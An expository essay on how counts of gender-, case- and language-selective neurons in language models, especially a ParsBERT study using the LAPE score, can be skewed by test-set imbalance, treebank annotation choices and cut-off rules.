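# Class imbalance and annotation effects in counts of selective neurons

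## How selective neurons are found and counted

A selective neuron is a unit in an artificial neural network that responds more to one category of input than to others. It might respond more to pictures of ladybirds than to other pictures, to French than to other languages, or to neuter words than to masculine or feminine ones. Researchers look for such neurons to understand how a network organises what it learned in training, and they often report how many they found for each category. These counts can be very lopsided. Basirat, Namazifard and Baradaran Hemmati (2026), in *A Computational Approach to Language Contact*, searched a Persian language model for neurons selective for grammatical gender and found that most of them were selective for neuter.

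If most selective neurons prefer neuter words, the network may treat those words differently. But the count also depends on which text the researchers used, how annotators labelled it, and how strong a preference a neuron needed to qualify. Any of these can give one category the majority even when the network favours none.

### Neurons and labelled tokens

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each of its layers turns every token into a long list of numbers. *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi, 2021) defines a neuron as the output of a single dimension of any component of the network. One layer of BERT, a widely used language model, outputs 768 such values per token. A neuron's value on a given token is called its activation. Activations depend on context, so the same word can produce different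 activations in two sentences.

The definition is broad enough that two studies of neurons can count different things. Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, count units inside the feed-forward block, the part of a layer that expands a token's list of numbers, passes each number through an activation function and shrinks the list again. The largest model they examined, LLaMA-2 with 70 billion parameters, has about 2.29 million such units. Basirat and colleagues instead count dimensions of a layer's output. Their model, ParsBERT, has twelve layers of 768 dimensions, or 9,216 neurons in all. The choice affects what it means for a neuron to be "on". The activation function in a feed-forward block squeezes negative inputs towards zero, so "above zero" is a sensible definition there. A layer's output doesn't come directly from such a function, so zero has no special meaning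 for its dimensions.

To connect neurons with grammar, a researcher needs text in which someone has marked each token for the property in question. The usual source is Universal Dependencies (UD), a collection of treebanks, which are texts that linguists have annotated for grammar under shared guidelines. Take the Russian sentence *Pis'mo ležalo na stole*, "The letter lay on the table". Its gender labels are:

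| Token | Meaning | Gender label |
|---|---|---|
| pis'mo | letter | neuter |
| ležalo | lay | neuter |
| na | on | none |
| stole | table | masculine |

Each possible value of the label (masculine, feminine, neuter) is a category. The preposition *na* is an unmarked token, and the researcher must either drop it or treat "no gender" as another category. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, drop such words. For example, they leave out the English word "pizza" when the attribute is gender. A category's prevalence is its share of the labelled tokens. Here the sentence has one neuter noun and one masculine noun, but two of the three labelled tokens are neuter because the verb shares its subject's gender.

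### Grammatical gender

That repetition makes gender part of grammar. In *Number of Genders*, a chapter of the *World Atlas of Language Structures*, Corbett uses agreement as the defining test, so a language has gender only if other words change their form according to the type of noun they go with. In Russian, the verb "lay" is *ležal* after *žurnal* (magazine), *ležala* after *kniga* (book) and *ležalo* after *pis'mo* (letter). Only the noun accounts for the difference, so *žurnal* is masculine, *kniga* feminine and *pis'mo* neuter. *Djadja* (uncle) ends in *-a*, as many feminine nouns do, but takes masculine agreement, so a noun's ending is not enough to determine its gender.

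More than half of the 256 languages in Corbett's sample have no gender. Fifty have two genders, 26 have three, and the groups with more genders are smaller. French and Spanish have masculine and feminine, German and Russian also have neuter, English shows gender only in its pronouns, and Persian has no gender.

Universal Dependencies' *Gender*, the guideline for its gender labels, treats gender as usually a fixed property of nouns and an inflection on the words that agree with them. The Spanish adjective *grande*, for example, has one form for both genders, and the guideline lets annotators either leave its gender blank or fill it in from the context. The two options give different numbers of labelled tokens for the same text.

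Languages with gender also tend to have a default gender, which speakers use when nothing else determines the choice. In the languages of western Europe, this is usually the masculine. In Spanish, *los padres*, literally "the fathers", can mean a father and a mother, and *Revisiting Masculine and Feminine Grammatical Gender in Spanish* cites a corpus in which 82 percent of gendered loanwords were masculine. In French, *étudiants* can refer to students of both sexes, as *Neutral is not fair enough* explains, while *étudiantes* can only refer to women. Words borrowed into Italian, such as *il software*, mostly become masculine, and *Effects of markedness in gender processing in Italian as a heritage language* reports that 60 percent of Italian nouns are masculine.

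In Russian, masculine is the most frequent gender and neuter the least frequent, according to Magomedova and Slioussar (2023), in *Gender variation and gender markedness in Russian nouns*. Yet Russian uses the neuter in impersonal sentences, where there is no noun to agree with. *Gender Agreement Attraction in Russian* concludes that neuter appears to be the grammatical default, and that masculine is the standard option only for people and some other animate beings. "Default" can therefore mean the most common gender or the fallback form, and these can differ. A neuter majority among selective neurons is odd under the first meaning, because neuter would have the fewest if neuron counts followed noun frequency.

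### From labelled text to a count

Probing is the best-known way to find out what a network has learned about grammar. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, describes it as training a classifier, or probe, to predict a linguistic property from the model's internal representations. If the probe can predict a word's gender from 768 numbers, those numbers contain information about gender. But the probe usually uses all the numbers at once, so its accuracy alone does not show which neurons carry the information.

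Some researchers use a probe to find individual neurons, for instance by ranking neurons by the weights the probe gives them. Antverg and Belinkov found a problem with judging such rankings by probe accuracy, as earlier work had done. They paired each of two probes with several rankings across 156 combinations of language, attribute and layer. In about half of the combinations, one probe did better with a random or deliberately reversed ranking than the other did with the ranking that was supposed to be its best, so accuracy depended on the probe as much as on the neurons. The alternative, which Sajjad and colleagues call a corpus-based method, is to compute statistics directly from the activations, without a probe. Most of the counts of selective neurons discussed here come from such methods.

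The researcher first runs the labelled sentences through the network and records the activation of every neuron on every token. *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* (2023) uses z(n, w) for the activation of neuron n on word w. Where the model has split a word into pieces, Antverg and Belinkov average over the pieces, so each word has one value per neuron. For ParsBERT and the sentence about the letter, this would give 9,216 values for each of four words.

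For each neuron, the researcher then groups the activation values by the token's label (neuter, masculine or feminine) and reduces the groups to a single score. Antverg and Belinkov average each group and add up the differences between the averages, which gives a high score to a neuron whose activation depends on gender. Their score ranks neurons for gender as a whole but does not show which gender a neuron is selective for, which is needed to count neurons by category.

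After scoring, the researcher ranks the neurons and applies a cut-off, the score a neuron must reach to qualify as selective. Basirat and colleagues keep the neurons at the extreme end of the ranking, discard those that are rarely active, and assign each remaining neuron to the category for which its activation preference is strongest. A category's selective count is the number of neurons assigned to it, and the category with the highest count is the dominant category. When the cut-off is a percentage of all neurons, as in Tang and colleagues' study, the researcher has largely chosen the total in advance, leaving only its division among the categories to be discovered.

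### The LAPE score

Basirat and colleagues scored neurons with language activation probability entropy (LAPE), which Tang and colleagues devised in 2024 to find neurons specific to one language, such as French or Japanese. LAPE starts with a neuron's activation probability for each category, which is the share of that category's tokens on which the neuron's value is above zero. If a neuron is above zero on 600 of 1,000 neuter tokens, its activation probability for neuter is 0.60.

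With n categories, a neuron has n activation probabilities, p₁ to pₙ. They need not sum to 1, since each is a share of a different set of tokens. LAPE divides each by their total and then takes the entropy, a standard measure of how evenly a distribution spreads:

p′ₖ = pₖ / (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ)

LAPE = −(p′₁ log p′₁ + p′₂ log p′₂ + … + p′ₙ log p′ₙ)

Suppose a neuron has activation probabilities of 0.60 for neuter, 0.10 for masculine and 0.10 for feminine. Dividing each by their sum, 0.80, gives 0.75, 0.125 and 0.125. With natural logarithms, the three terms of the entropy are 0.216, 0.260 and 0.260, so the neuron's LAPE is about 0.74. The highest possible LAPE for three categories is log 3, about 1.10, which a neuron has when its three probabilities are equal. The lowest is 0, for a neuron whose activation is above zero on only one category. A lower LAPE therefore means a more selective neuron.

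Dividing by the total removes the neuron's overall level of activity from the score. Probabilities of 0.006, 0.001 and 0.001 also give 0.74, although such a neuron is almost never on. Researchers therefore add an activation floor, a minimum activation probability below which they discard the neuron. A neuron can also score low without preferring a single category. One with probabilities of 0.60 for masculine, 0.60 for feminine and 0 for neuter has a LAPE of log 2, about 0.69. It counts as more selective than the neuter neuron in the example because it stays off for neuter. This suited Tang and colleagues, who wanted neurons that favour one or two languages. For gender, a rule that assigns each neuron to one category has to choose between masculine and feminine for such a neuron, based on whatever small difference the data happen to show.

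There is decent evidence, beyond the counts themselves, that LAPE finds neurons a model needs for a particular language. Tang and colleagues switched off the neurons they had found for one language and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text in each language. Predictions got worse mostly in the language whose neurons were switched off. When they replaced activation probabilities with average activations in the same formula, the effects spread to other languages.

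Basirat and colleagues later computed the LAPE score for parts of speech, case and gender instead of languages. The formula is the same, but the data are very different. Tang and colleagues had 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text per language, and every token in a French document counted as French. Basirat and colleagues used the parallel UD treebanks (PUD), which contain the same 1,000 sentences translated into many languages. Their eight test languages have between 17,000 and 28,000 tokens each, only some of those tokens have a gender, and the gender can change from one word to the next. They also report counts without switching any neurons off. The evidence supporting LAPE for languages therefore does not automatically extend to genders such as neuter.

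### Selectivity of a neuron and selectivity of a probe

The word "selectivity" has two meanings in this literature, one of which is a neuron's preference for a category. *Understanding Trained CNNs by Indexing Neuron Selectivity* (Rafegas, Vanrell and colleagues, 2017) measures this preference in image recognition by counting the kinds of object in the 100 images that activate a neuron most. Its index is 1 if all the images belong to one class and 0 if every image belongs to a different class. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) uses another index with the same range, based on a unit's average activity for each class. LAPE also measures preference for a category, but its scale is reversed, so lower values mean a stronger preference.

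In its other meaning, selectivity is a property of a probe. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, define it as the probe's accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on labels assigned at random to each word in the vocabulary. A probe that does well on random labels must have memorised words, so its success on real ones is weaker evidence about the network. On English parts of speech, a simple linear probe reached 97.2 percent on real labels and 71.2 percent on random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0. A more flexible probe reached 97.3 and 92.8 percent, for a selectivity of 4.5. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still uses the term this way, as do Antverg and Belinkov, even though their paper ranks individual neurons.

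Neither quantity can substitute for the other. If information about gender is spread thinly across hundreds of neurons, a probe may be highly selective on a layer in which no single neuron prefers any gender. Basirat and colleagues make the related point that a small count for a category in their own results does not mean that the model cannot encode it. From here on, selectivity means a neuron's preference for a category.

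### Imbalance in training text and in test text

Categories can be unequally frequent in the text used to train a network or in the text researchers later use to examine it. If one category is much more common in the training text, the network may develop more neurons for that category, fewer, or neurons of another kind. Having ten times as many neuter tokens in the test text, by contrast, can change only what the researchers measure, because the network's weights are already fixed.

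Many studies cannot separate the effect of the images a network was trained on from the effect of the images used to test it. Rafegas and colleagues found that certain colours were overrepresented among the colour-selective neurons in their network, and that these matched the colour biases of ImageNet, the image collection on which the network had trained. Because they also tested the network on ImageNet, there are two possible explanations. The network may have developed more neurons for the colours it saw most, or images in those colours may have filled each neuron's top 100 more easily because there were more of them.

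Tang and colleagues tested LLaMA-2, whose training text was mostly English, on the same number of tokens in each language. They found 836 neurons selective for English and roughly 5,000 to 6,150 for each of the six other languages. Unequal test samples cannot explain that gap, so the imbalance in the training text may be the cause. If so, the effect is the opposite of what one might expect, since the language with the most training text has the fewest selective neurons. Tang and colleagues speculate that a dominant language needs fewer neurons of its own. The English count may also be low because LAPE is a relative score, so a neuron that is active for English and every other language does not qualify as an English neuron, however much the model relies on it for English.

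Gender imbalance in the training data cannot explain the Persian result. ParsBERT was trained on about 3.9 billion tokens of Persian, which has no grammatical gender, so its training text contained no masculine, feminine or neuter agreement. The network may still have learned a distinction that tends to go with neuter in other languages, such as that between people and things, and neurons that track it could be mistaken for neuter neurons. If these neurons do not account for the majority, the remaining possible explanations are the test sentences, their labels and the counting rules.

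## Published studies in which one category holds most selective neurons

Basirat and colleagues designed the Persian study to investigate language contact, not to explain gender neurons. Language contact is what happens to languages when their speakers trade, migrate or conquer one another. Persian has borrowed heavily from Arabic, and also from Turkic languages, French, English and Russian. The researchers wanted to know whether a model trained only on Persian would carry traces of these languages. They presented their results in March 2026 at a workshop on Iranian languages in Rabat.

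### The design of the Persian study

Basirat and colleagues chose eight of the 21 languages in PUD, whose sentences come from news and Wikipedia. Arabic, Turkish, Hindi, English and French have had substantial contact with Persian. The study included Russian as a case of moderate contact and Japanese as a case of almost none. German has also had little contact with Persian. ParsBERT had not been trained on any of the eight languages.

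They ran the sentences through the model, recorded every layer's output for every token, and computed LAPE separately for four properties of the tokens: language, part of speech, case and gender. Case marking shows a noun's role in the sentence. In Russian, for instance, *nož* (knife) takes the instrumental form *nožom* when it means "with a knife". They picked case and gender because Persian has no gender and hardly any case marking.

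For each property they then added up each category's selective neurons over all layers.

### Four uneven counts

The counts came out uneven for every property.

| Property | Most selective neurons | Few or none | Where they are concentrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | neuter | masculine, feminine | layers 2 and 12 |
| Case | instrumental | nominative, genitive | layers 2 and 12 |
| Part of speech | adjectives, adverbs | pronouns, adpositions | earliest and upper layers |
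| Language | Japanese | English, French, German, Turkish | layer 2 and the top layers |

Most gender-selective neurons in nearly every layer are selective for neuter. Masculine and feminine stay low and rise only slightly near the top. Among case-selective neurons, the instrumental has the largest share. The dative, the case of the recipient, has a moderate peak in the early layers, and the accusative and locative rise mainly in the last layer. The nominative, which marks subjects, has very few neurons in any layer.

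The categories with the most selective neurons in these studies are not the most common ones. Subjects are much more common than instruments in ordinary text, and nouns are much more common than adverbs, yet the part-of-speech count found fewer selective neurons for nouns and verbs than for adjectives and adverbs. Token frequency alone therefore doesn't explain the counts.

Writing systems fit the language count much better than token counts do. The four languages without selective neurons all use the Latin alphabet, and each of the other four has a script that no other test language uses. Japanese has the most tokens, about 28,000, but French comes second with 24,000 and has no selective neurons, while Russian has some with 19,000.

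LAPE would produce this pattern even if the model processed all scripts the same way. Suppose one neuron activates above zero only on Japanese characters and another only on Latin letters. The first has a LAPE of 0. The second is equally active for English, French, German and Turkish, so its LAPE is log 4, about 1.39, and a strict cut-off will exclude it. ParsBERT could therefore have plenty of neurons for Latin text and still get a count of zero for each of those four languages. Tang and colleagues found a milder form of this overlap in LLaMA-2, where Chinese and Japanese shared about a quarter of their neurons, probably because the two languages share characters.

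Basirat and colleagues also point to script. ParsBERT's WordPiece tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, learned its vocabulary from Persian-script text, so the vocabulary overlaps very little with Japanese. The tokenizer replaces any word it cannot build from that vocabulary with a generic "unknown" token. If this happened to much of the Japanese text, some "Japanese" neurons may be responding to the unknown token rather than to Japanese. The study does not report how often this replacement occurred.

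### The explanation from varied meaning

Basirat and colleagues argue that neuter holds the majority because neuter nouns cover a broad range of objects and abstractions, which leads the model to spread them over many neurons, each handling part of the class. They think masculine and feminine nouns need fewer neurons because their meanings are often more limited. They explain the part-of-speech count similarly, since content words vary more in meaning than pronouns and prepositions. For the instrumental, they argue that Persian expresses the same relation with separate words, so the model has no compact way to represent it and relies on many weak cues.

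On this reading, a high count means that the processing of a category is spread across many neurons, not that the model favours the category or handles it well. A low count may only mean that the category shares its neurons with others. Citing the study as evidence that Persian models "prefer" neuter therefore goes beyond its conclusions.

The explanation is plausible, but I would not put much weight on it in this form.

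Many masculine and feminine nouns in German and Russian also name things rather than people, including the Russian words for "magazine" and "book". In the same discussion, Basirat and colleagues describe gender in three-gender languages as largely arbitrary, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that neuter nouns have a distinctive range of meanings. Varied meaning also doesn't explain why adverbs have more neurons than nouns, since nouns surely vary in meaning at least as much.

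The explanation also requires a low activation floor, and the study does not report the floor it used. A neuron that fires on only a tenth of neuter nouns and on nothing else has activation probabilities of 0.10, 0 and 0. Its LAPE is 0, the best possible score, but any floor above 0.10 removes it.

Most importantly, the explanation came after the result. The study does not measure how varied the nouns of each gender are. If masculine had had the most selective neurons, its role as the default gender in many languages could have been offered as the explanation just as easily.

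For now, the study is best treated as a case report. LAPE, applied to this model and these sentences, puts most gender-selective neurons under neuter. Other researchers can try to reproduce this, but a single result can't establish the cause or whether another Persian model would behave the same way.

### Earlier counts by tag and by language

Researchers knew of uneven counts well before LAPE. In *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018) examined recurrent networks, an older design, which they had trained to translate or predict text. They trained a linear classifier to predict each word's grammatical tag from a network's activations. For each tag, they ranked the neurons by the size of their weights in the classifier and counted how many it took to reach 25 percent of the total weight.

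In the translation models, nouns, verbs and adjectives each needed several dozen neurons. The end-of-sentence marker and German postpositions needed fewer than ten, and the names of the months only a couple. Dalvi and colleagues concluded that networks spread open classes, which readily accept new words, over many neurons and concentrate closed classes in a few.

*Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues, 2020) found much the same in four newer models, including BERT. Interjections and the word "to" needed few neurons, and plural proper nouns needed many. In their survey, Sajjad and colleagues repeat the contrast between open and closed classes as a general finding.

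Neither study equalised the frequencies of the tags. Dalvi and colleagues trained their classifiers on 20,000 sentences drawn at random from the translation data, so the sample kept that data's imbalance between tags. Durrani and colleagues added Hewitt and Liang's control task, but they drew its random labels with the same frequencies as the real tags, so it did not reduce the imbalance.

That imbalance could affect the counts through the way the classifiers learn. Both studies penalised large weights during training, so a weight remains only if it improves the predictions enough to offset the penalty. A rare tag accounts for few of the predictions, so fewer of its weights tend to remain. Interjections are rare in the newspaper text that Durrani and colleagues used, which may partly explain why interjections needed so few neurons.

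Frequency alone can't explain how many neurons each tag needed. "To" needed few even though it is one of the most common words in English, while plural proper nouns are uncommon and needed many. A simpler explanation is that the tag for "to" covers a single word, which a classifier can recognise from very little information, whereas plural proper nouns include thousands of different names.

In the same study, BERT and another model, XLNet, both needed about 400 neurons to tag parts of speech almost as accurately as with all 9,984, but the counts for individual tags were much smaller in XLNet. Durrani and colleagues attribute this difference to overlap between tags. A neuron in BERT often serves several tags and is counted for each, while neurons in XLNet tend to serve fewer tags.

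Of these earlier studies, only the one by Tang and colleagues gave every category the same number of test tokens, and its counts were uneven anyway. In LLaMA-2 the odd one out was English, with very few neurons. In BLOOM, a model with a more even mix of training languages, it was a language with very many. Adding up the layer-by-layer counts for the version with 7.1 billion parameters gives these totals:

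| Language | Share of BLOOM's training text | Selective neurons |
|---|---|---|
| English | 33.68% | 445 |
| Chinese | 18.13% | 653 |
| French | 14.46% | 680 |
| Spanish | 12.16% | 918 |
| Vietnamese | 3.04% | 551 |
| Indonesian | 1.39% | 2,823 |

Indonesian has about 47 percent of the selective neurons, three times as much as any other language. Unequal test samples can't explain this. The counts generally rise as the share of training text falls, which suggests that training frequency matters, but there are only six languages and Vietnamese is a large exception. In LLaMA-2, Indonesian had the smallest share of training text but only about as many neurons as French and Spanish.

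So a category can hold nearly half the selective neurons even when the test text is balanced. Balancing the labels in the Persian study would remove one possible cause of the neuter majority, but the majority might well remain.

### Rival explanations for the neuter majority

Besides varied meaning, the neuter majority could come from sampling noise, confounding with language or script, or the cut-off rule. Basirat and colleagues do not report enough to choose between these explanations. They give the number of tokens in each language but not in each gender. They did not repeat the count on a balanced subsample, or with shuffled labels for a permutation null. They also do not explicitly say that they pooled the tokens of all eight languages before computing LAPE, although a single count per gender strongly suggests it.

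If varied meaning is the cause, neuter should keep its lead on a balanced subsample and within a single language. The lead should shrink when the researcher restricts the neuter tokens to one narrow kind of noun, such as names of materials. Masculine nouns for objects should also need many neurons, for the same reason.

If few tokens carry the neuter label, sampling noise will make the activation probabilities for neuter vary more, and some neurons will look selective for neuter by chance. Noise could also help explain why more neurons are selective for the instrumental than for the much more common nominative. It is a poor explanation for Japanese having the most selective neurons, since every language has at least 17,000 tokens and Japanese has the most. The direct test is to shuffle the gender labels, keeping their frequencies the same, and count the selective neurons again. If neuter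 still has the most by a similar margin, the original majority is not evidence about gender.

Language may confound comparisons between genders, because the genders do not all occur in the same languages. Of the eight languages, only German and Russian have a full neuter gender, and English has it only in pronouns. Arabic, French and Hindi have masculine and feminine words but no neuter. In a pooled sample, comparing neuter with masculine is partly a comparison of German and Russian with the other languages.

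A made-up example shows how this could create a neuter neuron. Suppose a neuron is above zero on 80 percent of Russian tokens and 10 percent of all others, whatever their gender. Suppose also that Russian supplies half of the neuter tokens but only a fifth of the masculine and feminine ones. The activation probabilities are then:

neuter: 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45

masculine and feminine: 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.24

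If selected, the neuron would be assigned to neuter, even though its activation does not depend on gender. Its LAPE is 1.05, just below the maximum of 1.10, so it would be selected only if few neurons had a stronger preference. This could plausibly happen in a model that never learned gender.

Several details of the study fit this explanation. Like the neuter, the instrumental is missing from some of the languages, including German and Arabic, though Russian has it. A separate probe recovered no information about gender in German or Russian, the main sources of neuter labels. The neurons for gender, case and language are also concentrated in similar layers, as they would be if many of them were the same neurons.

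The match between layers is weaker evidence than it looks, because Tang and colleagues found a similar pattern in a very different model. In the largest LLaMA-2, the second layer had about 7,000 language-specific neurons, most middle layers had only about 100 each, and the numbers rose again at the end. Early and late peaks may be common in LAPE counts. Russian had only a few neurons in the language count and German had none, which is also some evidence against confounding. But the cut-off limits the total for each property, so the strongly selective Japanese neurons could have displaced weaker Russian ones.

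Computing LAPE on German alone would help settle the matter. German has all three genders in one language and script, so differences in language or script could not produce a neuter majority there. Computing it on Russian alone would provide a second test.

The cut-off rule could also produce neuter's lead, alone or with noise or confounding. Basirat and colleagues kept neurons "within the lowest percentile" of LAPE scores. If that means the bottom 1 percent, as it did for Tang and colleagues, at most about 92 of ParsBERT's 9,216 neurons could qualify for gender, or fewer than eight per layer on average. The count would then describe only the most extreme neurons, where chance differences matter most, and the other 99 percent could lean towards masculine or feminine without affecting it. Repeating the count at several cut-offs would show whether neuter leads throughout the ranking or only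 among the lowest scores.

Noise and confounding depend on how many tokens in the test sentences carry each gender label and which languages they come from, both of which anyone can check.

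## What the gender labels in the treebanks contain

Most of the text in the Persian study was originally in English. According to Universal Dependencies' *UD German PUD*, 750 of the 1,000 PUD sentences were first written in English. The other 250 came from German, French, Italian or Spanish and were translated into the remaining languages through English. For most of the languages, Google annotated the translations under its own guidelines, and UD volunteers then converted the annotations to UD's format. Universities in Prague, Turku and Uppsala annotated Czech, Finnish and Swedish directly in that format. Because of these differences in annotation, the labels are much less consistent across languages than the sentences are.

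### How many tokens carry each gender

Universal Dependencies' *Treebank Statistics* breaks down the gender labels in Russian PUD by part of speech, and Universal Dependencies does the same for English and French. Adding up the parts gives these totals:

| Treebank | Masculine | Feminine | Neuter | All gendered tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 4,189 | 2,859 | 2,005 | 9,053 |
| English | 212 | 79 | 191 | 482 |
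| French | 7,084 | 5,467 | 0 | 12,551 |
| Together | 11,485 | 8,405 | 2,196 | 22,086 |

In the three treebanks combined, 52 percent of the gender labels are masculine, 38 percent feminine and 10 percent neuter. In English alone, feminine is rarer than neuter because "he" and "it" appear far more often than "she". A procedure that favoured the most frequent label would have produced a masculine majority in the Persian study, not a neuter one.

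German is the only other test language with a full neuter, and it can't change this ranking. For neuter to match feminine in the pool, German would need 6,209 more neuter tokens than feminine ones. In Universal Dependencies, 10,621 German tokens have a case label, including nearly all the nouns, articles and pronouns and most of the adjectives. Even if none of these were feminine, almost 60 percent would have to be neuter, and German has many feminine words, such as *Zeit* (time), *Regierung* (government) and *Stadt* (city).

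The gap is wider in Arabic and Hindi, since neither has a neuter. Universal Dependencies lists at least 4,412 masculine nouns and proper nouns in Arabic PUD and at least 3,145 masculine nouns in Hindi PUD. The full totals must be higher, because other parts of speech in these languages also carry gender. In a larger Hindi treebank, Universal Dependencies lists 26,218 gendered adpositions, which function like English prepositions.

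### What counts as neuter

Basirat and colleagues explained the neuter majority by the varied meanings of neuter nouns. But only 53 percent of the neuter tokens in Russian and English combined are nouns. In English none are, because the treebank marks gender only on third-person singular pronouns. The English neuter tokens are all "it", "its" or "itself", so a neuron selective for neuter in English would be selective for one pronoun.

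The Russian neuter is broader, but its mix of words differs from that of the other two genders:

| Part of speech in Russian PUD | Masculine | Feminine | Neuter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nouns | 53% | 53% | 58% |
| Proper nouns | 17% | 12% | 1% |
| Adjectives | 10% | 18% | 16% |
| Verbs and auxiliaries | 12% | 9% | 10% |
| Pronouns | 4% | 2% | 11% |
| Determiners and numerals | 3% | 5% | 4% |

Words labeled neuter include almost no names and unusually many pronouns, mostly words like *èto* (this) and *čto* (what). Some of the most frequent neuter adjectives, such as *nužno* (necessary) and *vozmožno* (possible), typically appear in impersonal sentences and are neuter only by default, so their label is unrelated to the varied meanings of neuter nouns.

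A neuron could respond to this mix without responding to gender. A neuron that is above zero on every gendered Russian pronoun and on nothing else would have activation probabilities of 0.107 for neuter, 0.039 for masculine and 0.023 for feminine. Its LAPE would be 0.90, and it would be assigned to neuter. An activation floor might remove this neuron because it is seldom on. But if the floor is low, the neuron would count as a neuter neuron even in a study of Russian alone, because restricting the count to one language removes differences between languages but not between parts of speech.

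German has a similar problem. Its common neuter proper nouns include *China*, *Frankreich* (France), *Paris* and *Russland* (Russia), so a neuron that responds to places could be mistaken for a neuter neuron. This could not happen in Russian, where only 16 proper nouns are neuter. Labels for the same country also differ between languages. China is neuter in German, masculine in Russian (*Kitaj*) and feminine in French (*la Chine*).

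Some differences in gender labels come from the annotators rather than the languages. Spanish and Galician are closely related, and neither divides its nouns into three genders. According to Universal Dependencies, Galician PUD has 330 neuter tokens and Spanish PUD has none. The Galician tokens are all pronouns, including *isto* (this), *iso* (that) and *nada* (nothing). Spanish PUD labels *esto* and *eso*, the equivalents of *isto* and *iso*, as masculine. A researcher who switched from one treebank to the other would gain or lose a gender category, even though both contain the same 1,000 sentences.

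### Agreement, blanks and default labels

Grammar and annotation both affect how often a noun's gender is repeated in the labels of other words. Russian adjectives show gender only in the singular, and all but one of the 1,274 with a gender label are singular. Plural nouns keep their labels, because a noun's gender doesn't depend on its number. "New city" therefore yields two masculine labels, and "new cities" yields one. Verbs show gender mainly in the past tense, and 62 percent of them have no gender label.

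German articles and adjectives don't distinguish gender in the plural either. In the German treebank, the plural article has no gender label, but plural adjectives often have one, which can only come from the noun.

French annotators went furthest in filling in labels from the context. Practically every determiner has a gender, including *les* (the, plural) and *l'* (the, before a vowel), whose forms are the same for masculine and feminine. Because the PUD texts are parallel, the effect of such choices is easy to see in the number of gendered tokens:

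| Gendered tokens | French | Spanish | Galician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nouns | 4,672 | 4,706 | 4,545 |
| Determiners | 3,873 | 3,325 | 3,809 |
| Adjectives | 1,619 | 1,288 | 53 |
| Proper nouns | 970 | 709 | 3 |
| Pronouns | 478 | 619 | 924 |
| Numerals | 4 | 430 | 9 |

The three languages have about the same number of nouns labeled for gender, but Galician has almost no labeled adjectives. This gap comes from the annotation rather than Galician grammar, since the 1,378 unlabeled adjectives include *novo* and *nova*, the masculine and feminine forms of "new". Spanish annotators left *posible* (possible) unlabeled, which makes sense because it has the same form for both genders, but they labeled *nacional* (national), which also has one form for both.

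The way a treebank labels numerals can make a neuron appear selective for gender. The Spanish treebank gives a gender to nearly every numeral, including those written in digits, and 87 percent of those labels are masculine. Numerals make up 5.3 percent of all masculine tokens in Spanish and 1.2 percent of all feminine ones, so a neuron that responds to numbers would be about four times as likely to be on for a masculine token as for a feminine one. The same neuron would have no noticeable gender preference on the French treebank, where only 4 of 451 numerals have a gender.

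A word can also be labeled masculine when it agrees with nothing. According to Universal Dependencies, all 99 gendered auxiliaries in French PUD are masculine. They are the participles *été* (been) and *fait* (made), and *été* never changes its form. Participles of ordinary verbs are masculine 78 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent for nouns. In *elle a déclaré* (she declared), the participle is masculine although the subject is a woman. This alone would make a neuron that responds to past participles look selective for masculine gender.

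The set of categories also varies. Swedish has merged masculine and feminine into one "common" gender, so the Universal Dependencies treebank Swedish PUD has 4,133 common and 1,768 neuter tokens. Even *han* (he) and *hon* (she) are labeled common. Adding Swedish to the Russian, English and French pool would nearly double the number of neuter tokens but add no masculine or feminine ones.

Czech annotators can give a word two genders when its form fits both. Universal Dependencies counts 670 such tokens in Czech PUD, about 7 percent of the tokens with a gender label. Past-tense forms like *řekla* (said) can be feminine singular or neuter plural, and 203 verbs have that double label. Only 2 verbs are labeled feminine alone, compared with 502 masculine and 102 neuter. Dropping ambiguous tokens would therefore remove nearly all the feminine verbs and make a neuron for past-tense verbs look selective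 for masculine or neuter gender.

A treebank's labels can change between editions. The French treebank has 12,551 gendered tokens in the edition counted here and 12,662 in another edition from Universal Dependencies. The noun counts are identical, and almost all of the difference comes from pronouns, mainly the reflexive *se*, which one edition labels more often than the other. A difference of less than 1 percent is unlikely to matter for the neuter majority, but Basirat and colleagues don't name the release they used, so nobody can recover their exact label counts.

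### When a Russian neuron looks neuter

The label counts can replace the made-up shares in the earlier example of a Russian neuron that ends up under neuter. In the pool of Russian, English and French, Russian supplies 91 percent of the neuter tokens but only 36 percent of the masculine and 34 percent of the feminine ones. Take a neuron that is above zero on 60 percent of Russian tokens and 5 percent of all others, whatever their gender. Its activation probabilities are:

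neuter: 0.91 × 0.60 + 0.09 × 0.05 = 0.55

masculine: 0.36 × 0.60 + 0.64 × 0.05 = 0.25

feminine: 0.34 × 0.60 + 0.66 × 0.05 = 0.24

The neuron is more than twice as likely to be on for a neuter token as for a masculine or feminine one.

The partial counts for Arabic and Hindi make the problem worse. Including them reduces Russian's share of the masculine tokens to at most 22 percent and the neuron's activation probability for masculine to 0.17 or less. German has the opposite effect because it adds neuter tokens on which the neuron is mostly off. If German had as many neuter tokens as Russian, the probability for neuter would fall to 0.31 but still be the highest.

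In the three-language pool its LAPE is 1.02, so like the neuron in the earlier example, it qualifies only if few other neurons score lower. A neuron with activation probabilities of 0.45, 0.50 and 0.55 scores 1.095, and if nearly all of ParsBERT's neurons have similar probabilities, 1.02 could be low enough.

The small number of Russian neurons in the study's language count is only weak evidence against this explanation, because Japanese neurons may have displaced others from the count. With eight languages, the neuron in the example has a language LAPE of about 1.4. Japanese has no gender labels, so if the researchers dropped unmarked tokens, the Japanese neurons had no special advantage in the gender count. Basirat and colleagues also found that a probe could recover a lot of information about whether a token was Russian. The model could therefore have many neurons that lean towards Russian,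 even if few of them pass the cut-off.

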